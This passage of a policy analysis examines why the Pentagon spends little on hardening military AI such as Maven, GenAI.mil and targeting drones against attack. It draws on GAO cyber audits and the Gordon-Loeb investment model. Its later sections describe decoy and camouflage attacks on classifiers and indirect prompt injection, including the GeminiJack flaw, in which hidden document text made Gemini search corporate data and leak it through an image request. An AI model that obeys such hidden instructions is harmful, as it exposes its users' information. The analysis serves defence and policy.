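Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fix for a target classifier costs $5 million. Without it, there is a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that costs the service $100 million, so the expected loss is $2 million a year. The system is in use for 20 years, and the manager stays for three.

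| | Service (20 years) | Manager (3 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one attack | 33% | 6% |
| Expected loss without the fix | $40 million | $6 million |
| Net gain if the fix stops every attack | $35 million | $1 million |
| Net gain if the fix stops half of attacks | $15 million | Loss of $2 million |

The fix is a good deal for the service even if it works only half the time. Over the manager's three years, it barely pays for itself if it works perfectly and loses money if it doesn't. The manager has even less reason to buy it, because the $5 million comes out of his budget while the $100 million loss from an attack would fall on the service. There is also a 94 percent chance that no attack comes while he is there. If he leaves before troops receive the system, that chance rises to 100 percent, and the fix can only hurt his record.

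Attempts to keep programme managers in their posts longer date back to the 1950s, according to Acquisition Talk's blog post *The problem of program manager tenure in DoD* (2023). In 1984 Congress passed a law setting four-year tours, but a congressional subcommittee later found that the average had fallen below two years. GAO found an average tenure of about 17 months across 39 major programmes it had examined since 2001, according to Government Executive's *Defense acquisition chief requires program managers to sign tenure agreements* (2008). Ellen Lord, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, told a Senate hearing that military managers often left early because they were promoted or needed other experience to be promoted.

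The Pentagon is again trying to keep programme managers in their posts for longer. Under a November 2025 memo, they will serve at least four years, with incentive pay that depends on delivery times, competition and mission outcomes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). In the invented example, a fourth year would raise the expected loss during the manager's tenure to $8 million. A fix that stopped half of attacks would save $4 million, which is still less than the fix costs.

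The new incentives mostly reward speed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the executives above the programme managers will be scored on prototypes, operational capability, production and schedules. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, has asked whether to deliver a weapon now without the last 10 percent of its capability, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon wants ‘calculated’ risk culture in weapons buying revamp*. Resistance to a rare attack could easily be part of that 10 percent. But the same pay scheme would reward hardening if leaders counted attack tests among the "mission outcomes".

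This explanation would look weaker if programmes with long-serving managers protected their AI no better than others. Nobody appears to have made that comparison. The explanation is also of little use for AI tools that commands buy from their operating accounts, which may have no programme manager.

### Nobody has to ask for hardening

Suppliers build what their contracts require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) quotes Pentagon guidance: "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it."

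The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of people in the Pentagon, industry and allied countries for *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*. The paper lists questions that managers of military AI programmes should be ready to answer about the mission, data, computing, talent, user feedback and budget. None of the six main questions is about enemy attack, which suggests that resisting attack was not among the interviewees' main concerns in 2023. However, CSIS was studying obstacles to adoption, and a manager can get AI into use without hardening it against attack.

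There is also no senior official clearly responsible for hardening AI. The Pentagon took years to settle what its central AI office was responsible for, and in 2023 it still had no department-wide guidance on buying AI.

The 2026 defence act will test this explanation, because it requires both an AI security policy and security standards for contracts. If suppliers start to deliver models that withstand test attacks, the missing requirement was probably a large part of the problem. If the Pentagon writes the rules and little changes, the cause is more likely to be money, skills or incentives.

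### Protection that works leaves nothing to show

The benefits of fielding AI are much easier to count than the benefits of protecting it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official as saying that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. Officials can't offer a similar figure for attacks prevented, because if nobody fools a classifier in a given year, its owner can't tell whether the hardening worked or nobody tried.

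Failures can be just as hard to see. The Cipher Brief pointed out that a compromised model may work normally most of the time, so ordinary security monitoring can miss the compromise. Few attacks on military AI are publicly known, and a government that discovers one has good reason to keep it secret.

But the Pentagon does prepare for attacks that have never happened. It spends billions of dollars on missile defence, though no country has fired a nuclear missile at the United States. The lack of visible attacks probably matters more when officials also find the threat hard to imagine or do not know it exists. If a well-publicized attack on military AI led to no new spending on hardening, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

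### There is no proven defence to buy

It is much harder to write a contract for defending a classifier than for armour. A buyer of armour can specify the shell it must stop and fire one at a sample, but an attacker who learns about a classifier's defence can often get around it. The Cipher Brief quoted NIST researchers who wrote in 2024 that available defences "currently lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks". A manager may therefore doubt that his $5 million would buy anything.

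This helps to explain why the Pentagon has not ordered a hardened product, but it does not explain the small research budget. Militaries usually fund research when a need has no solution, yet DARPA ended GARD and left work on defence out of SABER. The Pentagon also buys plenty of imperfect technology, including AI that makes mistakes even when no enemy interferes. And some partial protection is already available, such as limiting what an AI agent is allowed to do.

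### An enemy's models are secret and keep changing

An American team that wants to fool a Chinese classifier may not know its design, its training data or which sensors feed it. Even if spies steal a copy, the Chinese developers may retrain the model before the team can use an attack based on that copy.

Project Maven shows how much a military model can depend on fresh data. A former official quoted by CSIS put the project's research budget at $257 million a year and said 400 people worked on labelling images. Much of its early data came from deserts in Africa and the Middle East, so the project would have needed new data to perform equally well elsewhere. If China also adapts its models to each region, an attack that works in one place could fail in another.

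However, an attacker does not always need this knowledge. In the umbrella experiments, researchers fooled commercial drones whose tracking software they had never seen. Decoys do not require a copy of the enemy's model either. Cheap drones are also hard to keep out of enemy hands. According to Steckler, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law supplies AI guidance modules at $300 per drone. An army that recovered a working module could practise attacks on it.

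The explanation would fail completely if the Pentagon already had a large secret programme for attacking enemy AI, because the offensive side would then not be lagging.

### Few people have both the skills and the clearance

To test a military model by attacking it, a team needs to understand machine learning and hacking and have clearance to see the system. A former leader of digital work at the CIA wrote in The Cipher Brief that people who know both machine learning and cybersecurity are rare, and that many organizations keep their AI developers and security staff in separate teams.

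Pay and hiring make the shortage worse. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), test officials said that staff tended to leave for much better-paid private jobs once they had gained experience. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 40 of the 48 weapon programmes assessed had problems with their acquisition workforce, and 37 had lost staff. One programme needed eight months to a year to hire someone from outside government, obtain their clearance and train them. Another lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them. The 2026 figures cover acquisition staff in general, not people who attack AI.

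The shortage also slows the fielding of AI, so it can explain the gap only if it affects protection more, which it may. Engineers can build a commercial model without a clearance, and the Pentagon can then put it on GenAI.mil, but a tester attacking a model inside a classified command system needs access to that system. But DARPA received 51 bids for SABER, which is classified Secret. That suggests plenty of firms would do such work if the Pentagon paid for more of it, although it does not show how many had suitable staff ready.

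### A precedent in weapon cybersecurity

The Pentagon computerised its weapons long before it made a serious effort to protect them from hackers. A 2018 GAO audit found that nearly all major weapon programmes that went through operational testing from 2012 to 2017 had security weaknesses that could make a mission fail. For the audit, GAO reviewed reports of security tests from those years and interviewed testers, security experts and officials from nine major weapon programmes.

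The test teams mostly used simple methods. Two people got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several found default passwords online that nobody had changed. One team put a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again.

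Operators often failed to notice attacks. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone detecting it. Another team rebooted a system, but the system's operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a security assessment. Others dismissed test results as unrealistic because the testers had known more about the system than an enemy would. Test organizations and the National Security Agency disagreed because an enemy has far more time and money than a test team. The same dispute arises over white-box attacks on AI, which assume that the attacker knows the model's inner workings.

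The Pentagon had received many warnings about cyberattacks. The earliest on GAO's list is from 1991, when the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, wrote that society was becoming more vulnerable to attacks on computers. In 1996 GAO reported that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems. Yet officials and experts told GAO that Pentagon weapon buyers paid little attention to cybersecurity until about 2014.

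The history most strongly supports the explanation that nobody was required to ask for protection. Before 2015, the Pentagon's main policy on requirements did not call for programmes to include surviving a cyberattack among a weapon's most important features. Testers said programme offices tried to avoid security assessments by arguing that they had no security requirements to meet. Secrecy also hid failures. If hackers attacked a weapon, intelligence agencies would not give the details to the officials in charge of it, because the details were too highly classified.

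Protection can lag even when the remedy is obvious. Programmes had not changed default passwords, although doing so is free and works, so the lack of a proven defence was not the main problem.

Requirements then brought some improvement. The Pentagon issued or updated at least 15 policies and guidance documents after 2014, and by 2021 GAO found that the programmes it reviewed were doing or planning more security testing than earlier ones. But three of the five programmes whose contracts it examined had awarded them without any cybersecurity requirements. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps write guidance on putting such requirements into contracts, and the Army did so in 2022. In May 2026 Navy officials said they expected to finish the Navy's guidance, and to ensure that the Marine Corps had its own, by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

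Some of the progress may be reversing. In July 2026 GAO reported that fewer major programmes than a year earlier were completing key security assessments before the decisions they should inform. Among 19 programmes on the Pentagon's fast "middle tier" route, four had done the assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 the year before. Some of the others planned to test later, when flaws are harder to fix. In its 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the Pentagon also decided to eliminate the requirements system that included the 2015 rule on surviving cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the replacement keeps the rule.

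The lag could be longer for AI than for these weapons because a pattern that fools a classifier may have no known fix, unlike many cyber weaknesses. It could also be shorter because AI updates are easier to deliver, at least for software on a central server. Officials from one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days but could need months to test them. A supplier can replace a language model much faster, although the new version may lose protection that the old one had. Suppliers of commercial AI also have their own reasons to prevent prompt injection, which threatens their civilian customers too.

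Congress has also moved faster this time. Research on attacks that fool AI was rare before 2014, and the law requiring an AI security policy came about 11 years later, in 2025. But the precedent can't show how vulnerable military AI is, because for weapons GAO had years of reports from teams that had broken into them, and no comparable reports on military AI are public.

### What experts blame

The experts who think AI protection is too weak disagree about the cause. Matheny, who had run an agency that funded AI research, emphasized the small share of money going to security. The former CIA leader wrote in The Cipher Brief that "money is not the solution" and put more weight on talent, separate teams and leaders who treat AI like any other software, but also asked for substantial research funding. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) called awareness the most immediate need. It argued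 that current red-teaming checks whether models produce harmful content, but not whether an adversary has already influenced them through their training data.

Bastian pointed to the lack of a well-developed way to check battlefield AI for weaknesses. He runs the DARPA programme meant to supply one, so he has an interest in this explanation, as Matheny had in research funding. Both could still be right, since a lack of money could be why no such method exists.

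Other experts are more worried that the Pentagon is adopting AI too slowly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the department remains stuck in experiments, sometimes because of concerns about the military use of AI. Such concerns can delay a project without leading anyone to test how it would hold up against an enemy, so the Pentagon could be too cautious about using AI and still be careless about protecting it.

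Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the AI policy institute GovAI, describes eight barriers to adopting military AI, including culture, bureaucracy and technical problems. He notes that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. Culture, bureaucracy and a shortage of talent slow the fielding of AI as well as its protection, so they can't by themselves explain why protection is further behind.

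Incentives and requirements explain the difference better because they directly favour fielding. Hegseth's seven AI projects all have leaders and deadlines, but protecting AI from attack is not the stated purpose of any of them. Steckler doubts that speed and protection have to compete. He recommends investing in red-teaming and test environments because troops will use AI widely only if they trust it. He warns that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage them from adopting it.

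## Could the gap be smaller than it looks, or justified?

The Pentagon may do more to defeat enemy AI and protect its own than its public records show, or it may have good reasons to do little. At least five arguments support these possibilities. Some apply only to attacking an enemy's AI, and others only to hardening the Pentagon's own.

### Ordinary weapons already work against AI

An army can stop an enemy's AI by jamming the radio link that feeds the model, setting out decoys, hiding vehicles under nets or hacking the network. RAND found that simple tricks often worked better than sophisticated attacks on AI, and conventional defences also have far more money. The Cipher Brief reported that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut in a war. Under its Pentagon contract, for example, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, so troops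 can't build them into weapons or sensors.

However, cutting a connection does not disable a model that runs on the weapon itself, such as the AI guidance on some drones. The Army's Project ARIA, announced in March 2026 and still at an early stage, aims to develop AI that keeps working when communications are poor or blocked. Jamming will become less effective as armies field more AI of this kind.

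If jammers, decoys and hacking can defeat AI cheaply, China can use them against the Pentagon's AI too, which makes hardening it more urgent. These conventional methods are a good reason to spend less on specialized attacks against enemy AI, but not to spend less on protecting one's own.

### Suppliers may include hardening in the price

Ordinary AI contracts may include the cost of hardening without listing it separately. Makers of commercial language models also protect them for civilian customers, and the Pentagon benefits from that work without paying for all of it.

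Contracts may now require more protection. A 2026 White House national security memorandum on AI makes assurance a contract term, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so suppliers must deliver AI that is reliable, keeps working in unexpected conditions, follows the commander's intent and stays under control.

But "beyond expected conditions" could mean a sandstorm, so a supplier might meet that standard without a red team ever testing its system. GAO's audits of weapon cybersecurity also showed that programmes have a poor record of putting security requirements into contracts.

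Hidden costs could explain why the budget has no line for hardening, but not why there are no public test results. If suppliers had hardened their models, the Pentagon's testers could attack them and report how often the models failed. Hidden costs are a strong reason to doubt the spending ratio, which could be several times too low, but they are not evidence that the AI is protected.

### Nobody can attack an unknown model

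Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs AI models it has not released, so outsiders have "limited visibility into their true capabilities". The Pentagon might therefore do better to wait until the enemy fields a system, then study it and respond quickly. Open Arsenal, the Pentagon project meant to turn intelligence into weapons within hours, fits this approach.

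A quick response takes years of preparation, though. The Pentagon would need people who have attacked similar models before, somewhere to test the attack, and stand-in models to practise on. It could practise on some Chinese language models already, because their developers release them openly. One of these developers, DeepSeek, is part of the PLA's effort to modernize its military health care, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. A public model will differ from one in a Chinese command post, but attacks developed on one model often work on others.

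Uncertainty about the enemy therefore justifies delaying work on attacks against particular models, but not delaying training people and building test facilities. It doesn't justify delaying the hardening of the Pentagon's own models either, because the Pentagon can study those now, at least where its contracts allow.

### Delay can cost more than a flaw

Hegseth's January strategy rests on the view that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfect AI. He also wants the forces to keep "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt", as he put it in the Department of War memo. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said barriers in areas such as testing and security approval "are now treated as operational risks".

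There is a serious case for prioritising fast deployment. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that once rival models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to command systems. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team argued that falling behind in technology was the greatest danger, so an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later. The other team agreed that fast development was crucial but doubted that rapid acceleration was an effective strategy.

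In the war with Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to help prioritize targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Withholding those tools for further tests would have deprived the military of that help, but an enemy who corrupted them could have influenced the strikes.

Whether to delay an AI tool for attack testing depends on numbers the Pentagon has not published. Suppose a tool is worth $20 million a month to its users and a test delays it by two months, at a cost of $40 million. If the test has a 10 percent chance of catching a flaw an enemy would otherwise exploit, the delay pays off only if the attack would cost more than $400 million. An attack on an office assistant would probably cost less than that, while an attack on a system that recommends targets could cost much more.

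Testing also doesn't have to delay every user. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) recommends introducing AI in phases and giving the Pentagon its own experts to check suppliers' claims. In the invented example, if half the users received the tool during the test, the delay would cost $20 million and the threshold would fall to $200 million.

The article also argues that some fears about military AI are exaggerated. Several studies had found that language models tend to escalate simulated crises, but the article reports that telling a model to be cautious made this much less likely. That is a simple fix for a reliability problem, but it would be less dependable against an enemy, who could hide the opposite instruction in a document the model reads.

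Critics of the strategy sometimes overstate their case too. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* says the Pentagon measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by how well the technology works, but Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to measure the effect on missions. The argument for speed is convincing when a failure would do little harm or when troops urgently need a tool, but it does not justify fielding systems that help choose targets without first testing them against attacks.

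### Why harden a model that will soon be replaced?

If the Pentagon updates its models as often as Hegseth wants, protection built into one of them may not last long. In the previous section's invented example, the fix cost $5 million and the expected loss from attacks was $2 million a year. If the fix worked perfectly but was lost when the model was replaced after a month, it would save only about $167,000.

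The calculation changes if the Pentagon can reuse the work. Suppose it spends the $5 million on a set of attacks and repairs that it can apply to each new model for $50,000. Applying them to 12 models a year would cost $600,000. If the repairs stopped every attack, the Pentagon would save a net $1.4 million a year and recover the $5 million in about three and a half years.

Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues studied a similar problem for ordinary computer security in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025). In their model, protection loses value at a rate of 20 percent a year as technology changes. The best policy is to keep investing whenever another dollar of protection is worth more than it costs, and to adjust spending as attacks arrive. Protection that vanished every month would lose value much faster, so their results support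 hardening only if much of the work carries over from month to month.

Some protective work should remain useful after a model is replaced. Hegseth ordered programme managers to use modular designs so that they can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. A limit on what an AI agent may do can then stay in place when the model behind it changes. Many weaknesses will also remain, since new models are often vulnerable to the same attacks as old ones. Frequent replacement is also less relevant to a classifier inside a drone, which may go much longer without an update. It is a good reason not to pay for repairs to one short-lived model, but that reasoning applies poorly to reusable tests and protection around the model.

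### What share would be right?

All five arguments survive in part, but none of them justifies leaving an important system untested. They also give no figure for how much protection should cost. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, developed a way to estimate one for companies. Their model uses the following quantities:

- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds no protection.
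- *L* is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks.
- *z* is the extra spending on protection, beyond what the company already has.
- *S(z, v)*, the breach function, is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

Without extra protection, the expected loss is *vL*. The net benefit of spending *z* is [*v* − *S(z, v)*]*L* − *z*, the reduction in expected loss minus the cost. The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

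Gordon and Loeb studied two families of breach functions, *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β describe how well the spending works. For both families, the best level of spending is at most *vL*/*e*, or about 37 percent of the company's expected loss.

Suppose an attack on a military AI system would succeed with probability 0.2 and *L* is $10 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion, and dividing it by *e* gives a ceiling of about $736 million.

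Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the same ceiling holds for any log-convex breach function, meaning one where each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before. To prove this, let *r* be the optimal spending divided by the expected loss that remains after it. At the optimum, the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, and every earlier dollar cut the risk by at least as large a percentage, so the original expected loss must be at least *e*^*r* times the remaining one. Optimal spending is therefore at most *r*/*e*^*r* of the original expected loss, which is never more than 1/*e*.

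The ceiling is an upper limit on spending, not a recommended amount. The table uses Gordon and Loeb's first family with β = 1, keeps the expected loss at $2 billion, and varies only the effectiveness of the spending.

| Cost of halving the chance of a successful attack | Best spending | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Nothing | 20% |
| $1 billion | $414 million | 14% |
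| $500 million | $500 million | 10% |
| $20 million | $180 million | 2% |
| $200,000 | $20 million | 0.2% |

Low spending can be right either because protection hardly works or because it is very cheap. In this example, the middle count of public counter-AI spending, $15.5 million, would be the best amount if halving the risk cost either about $120,000 or just under $2 billion. Nobody has published what halving the risk really costs for a military AI system.

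A low ratio of counter-AI spending to AI spending does not by itself show that protection is underfunded, because the formula for the spending ceiling does not include the AI's price. For example, two AI systems could each cost $1 billion and have a vulnerability of 0.2. For an office assistant with an *L* of $50 million, the ceiling is $3.7 million, or 0.37 percent of the system's price. For a targeting system with an *L* of $10 billion, it is $736 million, or 74 percent. Spending 1 percent of the price on protection would be too much for the assistant and might be far too little for the targeting system.

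### Where the model fails in war

Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model was "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or catastrophic losses. The model assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average results, and so would treat a certain loss of $2 billion the same as a one-in-five chance of losing $10 billion. A government that might lose a war would probably pay extra to avoid the larger loss. It would also have to put a price on deaths and lost territory before it could use the formula.

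Gordon and Loeb treated the probability of an attack as fixed. Ebel and Mitra's *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who decides how many times to try. It adapts a model that RAND posed around 1951 for deploying weapons. In one example, a successful attack costs the defender $100,000 and earns the attacker the same amount, while each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. The attacker gives up once the chance of success per attempt falls below about 9.5 percent.

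When the initial vulnerability is below about 0.8, the defender's best choice is to spend enough on protection to deter the attacker. Just below that point, deterrence costs about $94,000, nearly as much as the whole loss, whereas the Gordon-Loeb ceiling would be about $29,000. Above it, the defender should spend nothing. Moderate spending on a very weak system can backfire, because the attacker may respond by trying more often.

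Attacks on AI can be much cheaper to attempt, since an attacker can practise on a copy. If each attempt cost $10, the attacker would give up only when the chance of success fell below about 0.01 percent, and no general defence keeps a skilled attacker's chances that low. Limiting the damage from a successful attack may then make more sense.

**Shared weaknesses.** The original model also leaves out linked risks. Suppose 20 programmes use the same AI model, each with a vulnerability of 0.2 and an *L* of $500 million. The ceiling for each programme is about $37 million, so none should pay for a $200 million repair alone. The ceiling for all 20 together is $736 million, so the repair could be worth paying for jointly. Lelarge found that separate decision-makers in a network invest too little because part of the benefit goes to others. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension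 of the model that adds the losses a breach causes to other people and organizations, which raises the ceiling.

**Other breach functions.** The 37 percent limit does not always hold, even for an ordinary company. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed breach functions that meet Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but make it worth spending up to half of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the share can approach 100 percent. In the $2 billion example, the ceiling would rise from $736 million to $1 billion in the first case and nearly $2 billion in the second. These functions describe situations where the last dollars spent on protection remove almost all the remaining risk, such as by closing the final route through which an AI agent could leak a file.

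Start-up costs raise the ceiling too. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company already had basic security. If the Pentagon first had to spend $300 million on red teams and test ranges, the ceiling in the example would rise to about $1.04 billion.

Callegaro and colleagues assumed that attacks come in bursts, with each one making others more likely for a while, as often happens after hackers discover a new weakness. In their model, a defender does better by raising spending after an attack than by spending at a constant rate. In war, waiting until after an attack may be too late, because an enemy could keep a weakness secret until the first day and then exploit it in many systems at once.

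Gordon and Loeb respond to critics who call their model static by saying that users can keep updating its inputs, according to their business school (Maryland Smith, 2026). That helps only if someone can measure the inputs. For military AI, testing a system with attacks before and after a repair would show how vulnerable it was and how much the repair reduced that vulnerability. Without such tests, the Pentagon can't show that its low spending is justified, and the Pentagon's critics can't calculate how much more it should spend.

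## What does the gap mean for systems already in use?

An attack on AI already in the field could cause a commander to strike a decoy, a sensitive document to reach an enemy, or a drone to miss its target. The harm depends on what the attacker can access and who checks the AI's work, which differ among the Maven Smart System, GenAI.mil and self-guiding drones. Public accounts describe no confirmed enemy attack on the AI in Maven or GenAI.mil, and the evidence from drone warfare is ambiguous. The attacks described here are therefore inferred from how the systems work, except where a source reports a real flaw.

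### Maven: a false target on a shared map

An attacker could insert false information into Maven at many points. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models search drone and satellite video and mark possible targets. A user can then select a target, compare the weapons that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program. Language-model tools also analyse documents that users upload.

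An enemy can attack the first step without breaking into the network, because he controls part of what the cameras see. He could paint a launcher so that no box appears around it, or build a decoy that gets a box. An intruder in one of the data sources could change the data, and the enemy could hide instructions for the language model in a document left for American troops to find.

The user would see no sign of these errors. If the software misses a launcher, the screen shows only desert. If it mistakes a decoy for a launcher, it draws the same yellow box it would draw around a real one. A false summary can also read as smoothly as a true one.

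The main remaining check is human approval, which may also be the last. Analysts are responsible for validating the AI's labels, but Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that once a person approves a target, parts of Palantir's software can automate the connection from sensor to weapon.

How much a human reviewer catches depends on the attack. A pattern that confuses software may look odd to a person, while a good decoy can fool both. If an intruder has altered the video, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all see the same false picture, so their three approvals provide no more protection than one.

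Older methods were slower but may have given people more chances to notice a contradiction. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of them. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that relied on more than 2,000.

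The pace of the war with Iran also left less time to question each target. Stanley said in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that 13,000 targets were struck in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day. More than 1,000 were struck on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. These averages do not show how long anyone spent on a target, because teams work in parallel and planners had probably chosen many targets before the war.

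Maven may be well protected, but too little is public for outsiders to tell. It runs on classified networks, which makes intrusion harder, but CSIS's account describes no test against deliberate deception. The inspector general's evaluation is secret, and DOT&E's latest annual report has no chapter on Maven.

### GenAI.mil: instructions hidden in ordinary documents

An attacker could reach GenAI.mil through almost anything its models read. That may include the public web, because the platform uses stored Google search results by default, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Staff can also build their own AI agents without writing code, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that they made more than 103,000 in under five weeks. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* advertises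 that these agents can take in various data sources and that colleagues can share them for immediate use.

A flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, a closely related commercial product, shows how such an attack could work. The security company Noma Labs found that hidden instructions could make Gemini search a company's emails, calendars and documents and send out the results. The victim only had to run an everyday search that brought up the attacker's text. The model then put the stolen information into a request for an image on an outside server, and the browser sent it when it tried to load the image. Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* explains that this looked like normal traffic.

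OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) dates the GeminiJack incident to 9 December 2025, the day the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with a government version of Gemini. Google had fixed the flaw by then, and there is no public evidence that the military version ever had it. But SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that in January 2026 other researchers described a similar flaw, also fixed, that could be exploited through text in a calendar invitation.

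Staff are supposed to review what an agent drafts before submitting it. A reviewer who knows the subject might catch a false statement but would not stop a leak, because the information is already out by the time the draft appears.

More is known about how GenAI.mil is protected than about how Maven is. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the military version of ChatGPT runs separately from the commercial one. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment for such models, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. The platform's three models, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, are all cleared for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). These measures make stored data harder to steal, but a separate environment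 does not stop a user from uploading a document with hidden instructions. The Pentagon has published no results of prompt-injection tests on the platform.

GenAI.mil may still be safer than having no approved tool, since staff might otherwise paste sensitive text into public chatbots. Emilia Probasco, a former Pentagon official, said Gemini's arrival was likely to improve security, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

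The possible harm is growing as the platform takes on more work. Officials do not want its models used for combat, but an Army corps has already used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise (Military Times, 2026). The Pentagon also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). An outsider would find it harder to get a document onto those networks, but a successful attack could expose or distort much more important information.

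### A drone that has lost its pilot

In simpler self-guiding drones, the pilot clicks on a target while the video link still works, and the drone keeps flying towards it after jamming cuts the link, as the Kyiv Independent explains. More advanced drones recognise military equipment themselves. A Ukrainian system described by Euromaidan Press (2026) marks a valid target automatically and steers the drone into its final dive.

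An enemy can alter what a drone's camera sees and can also study the drones it captures. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukrainian intelligence took apart a Russian V2U, a drone that searches for and selects its own targets, and identified its computer. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that a downed Shahed carried the same type of processor and an infrared camera. Neither report shows that the examiners recovered a working model. If they did, they could test paint and decoys against it.

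A pilot who has lost the link to a drone may never learn why it missed. One Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" and did badly with vehicles moving over rough ground. If an enemy deceived the AI, his unit could easily blame the miss on this weakness.

Once a drone loses its link, the only remaining checks are those on board. Ukraine's defence ministry says its system tells real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but gives no error rates. Russian forces are trying to counter such drones. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that Ukraine uses AI-guided drones in large numbers against supply lines. This shows the drones are useful, but not how often a well-made decoy would fool them.

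### Trust without a measurement

Ordinary tests measure how often a classifier is right when nobody interferes, but that figure may be a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. Suppose a classifier places 100 marks, of which 95 are on real guns. The enemy then sets out decoys, and the software marks 100 of those as well. Now only 95 of 200 marks are correct, or 47.5 percent, although the software has not changed. The commander sees more marks and may conclude that the enemy has brought more guns.

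Failures can go unnoticed even when no enemy causes them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warns that gaps in testing and too much trust make errors harder to detect in the field. Testing systems against attacks would give commanders at least some basis for deciding when to ask for a second source.

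Troops can also trust a system too little. If they learn that an enemy has fooled it once, they may ignore its correct warnings. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) argues that the technology is advancing faster than the testing and training troops need in order to trust it. He recommends red-teaming AI in conditions it was not trained on, so that troops have good reason to trust it.

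### When one model fails everywhere

Using one model for many jobs makes failures happen together, though it does not necessarily raise their average number. The table compares ten models that fail independently with ten copies of one model. In both cases, each system has a 10 percent chance of failing under a particular attack.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of systems that fail | 1 | 1 |
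| Chance that at least one fails | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

An army can usually cope with losing one system in ten. Losing all ten at once would be much worse, even if it were less likely.

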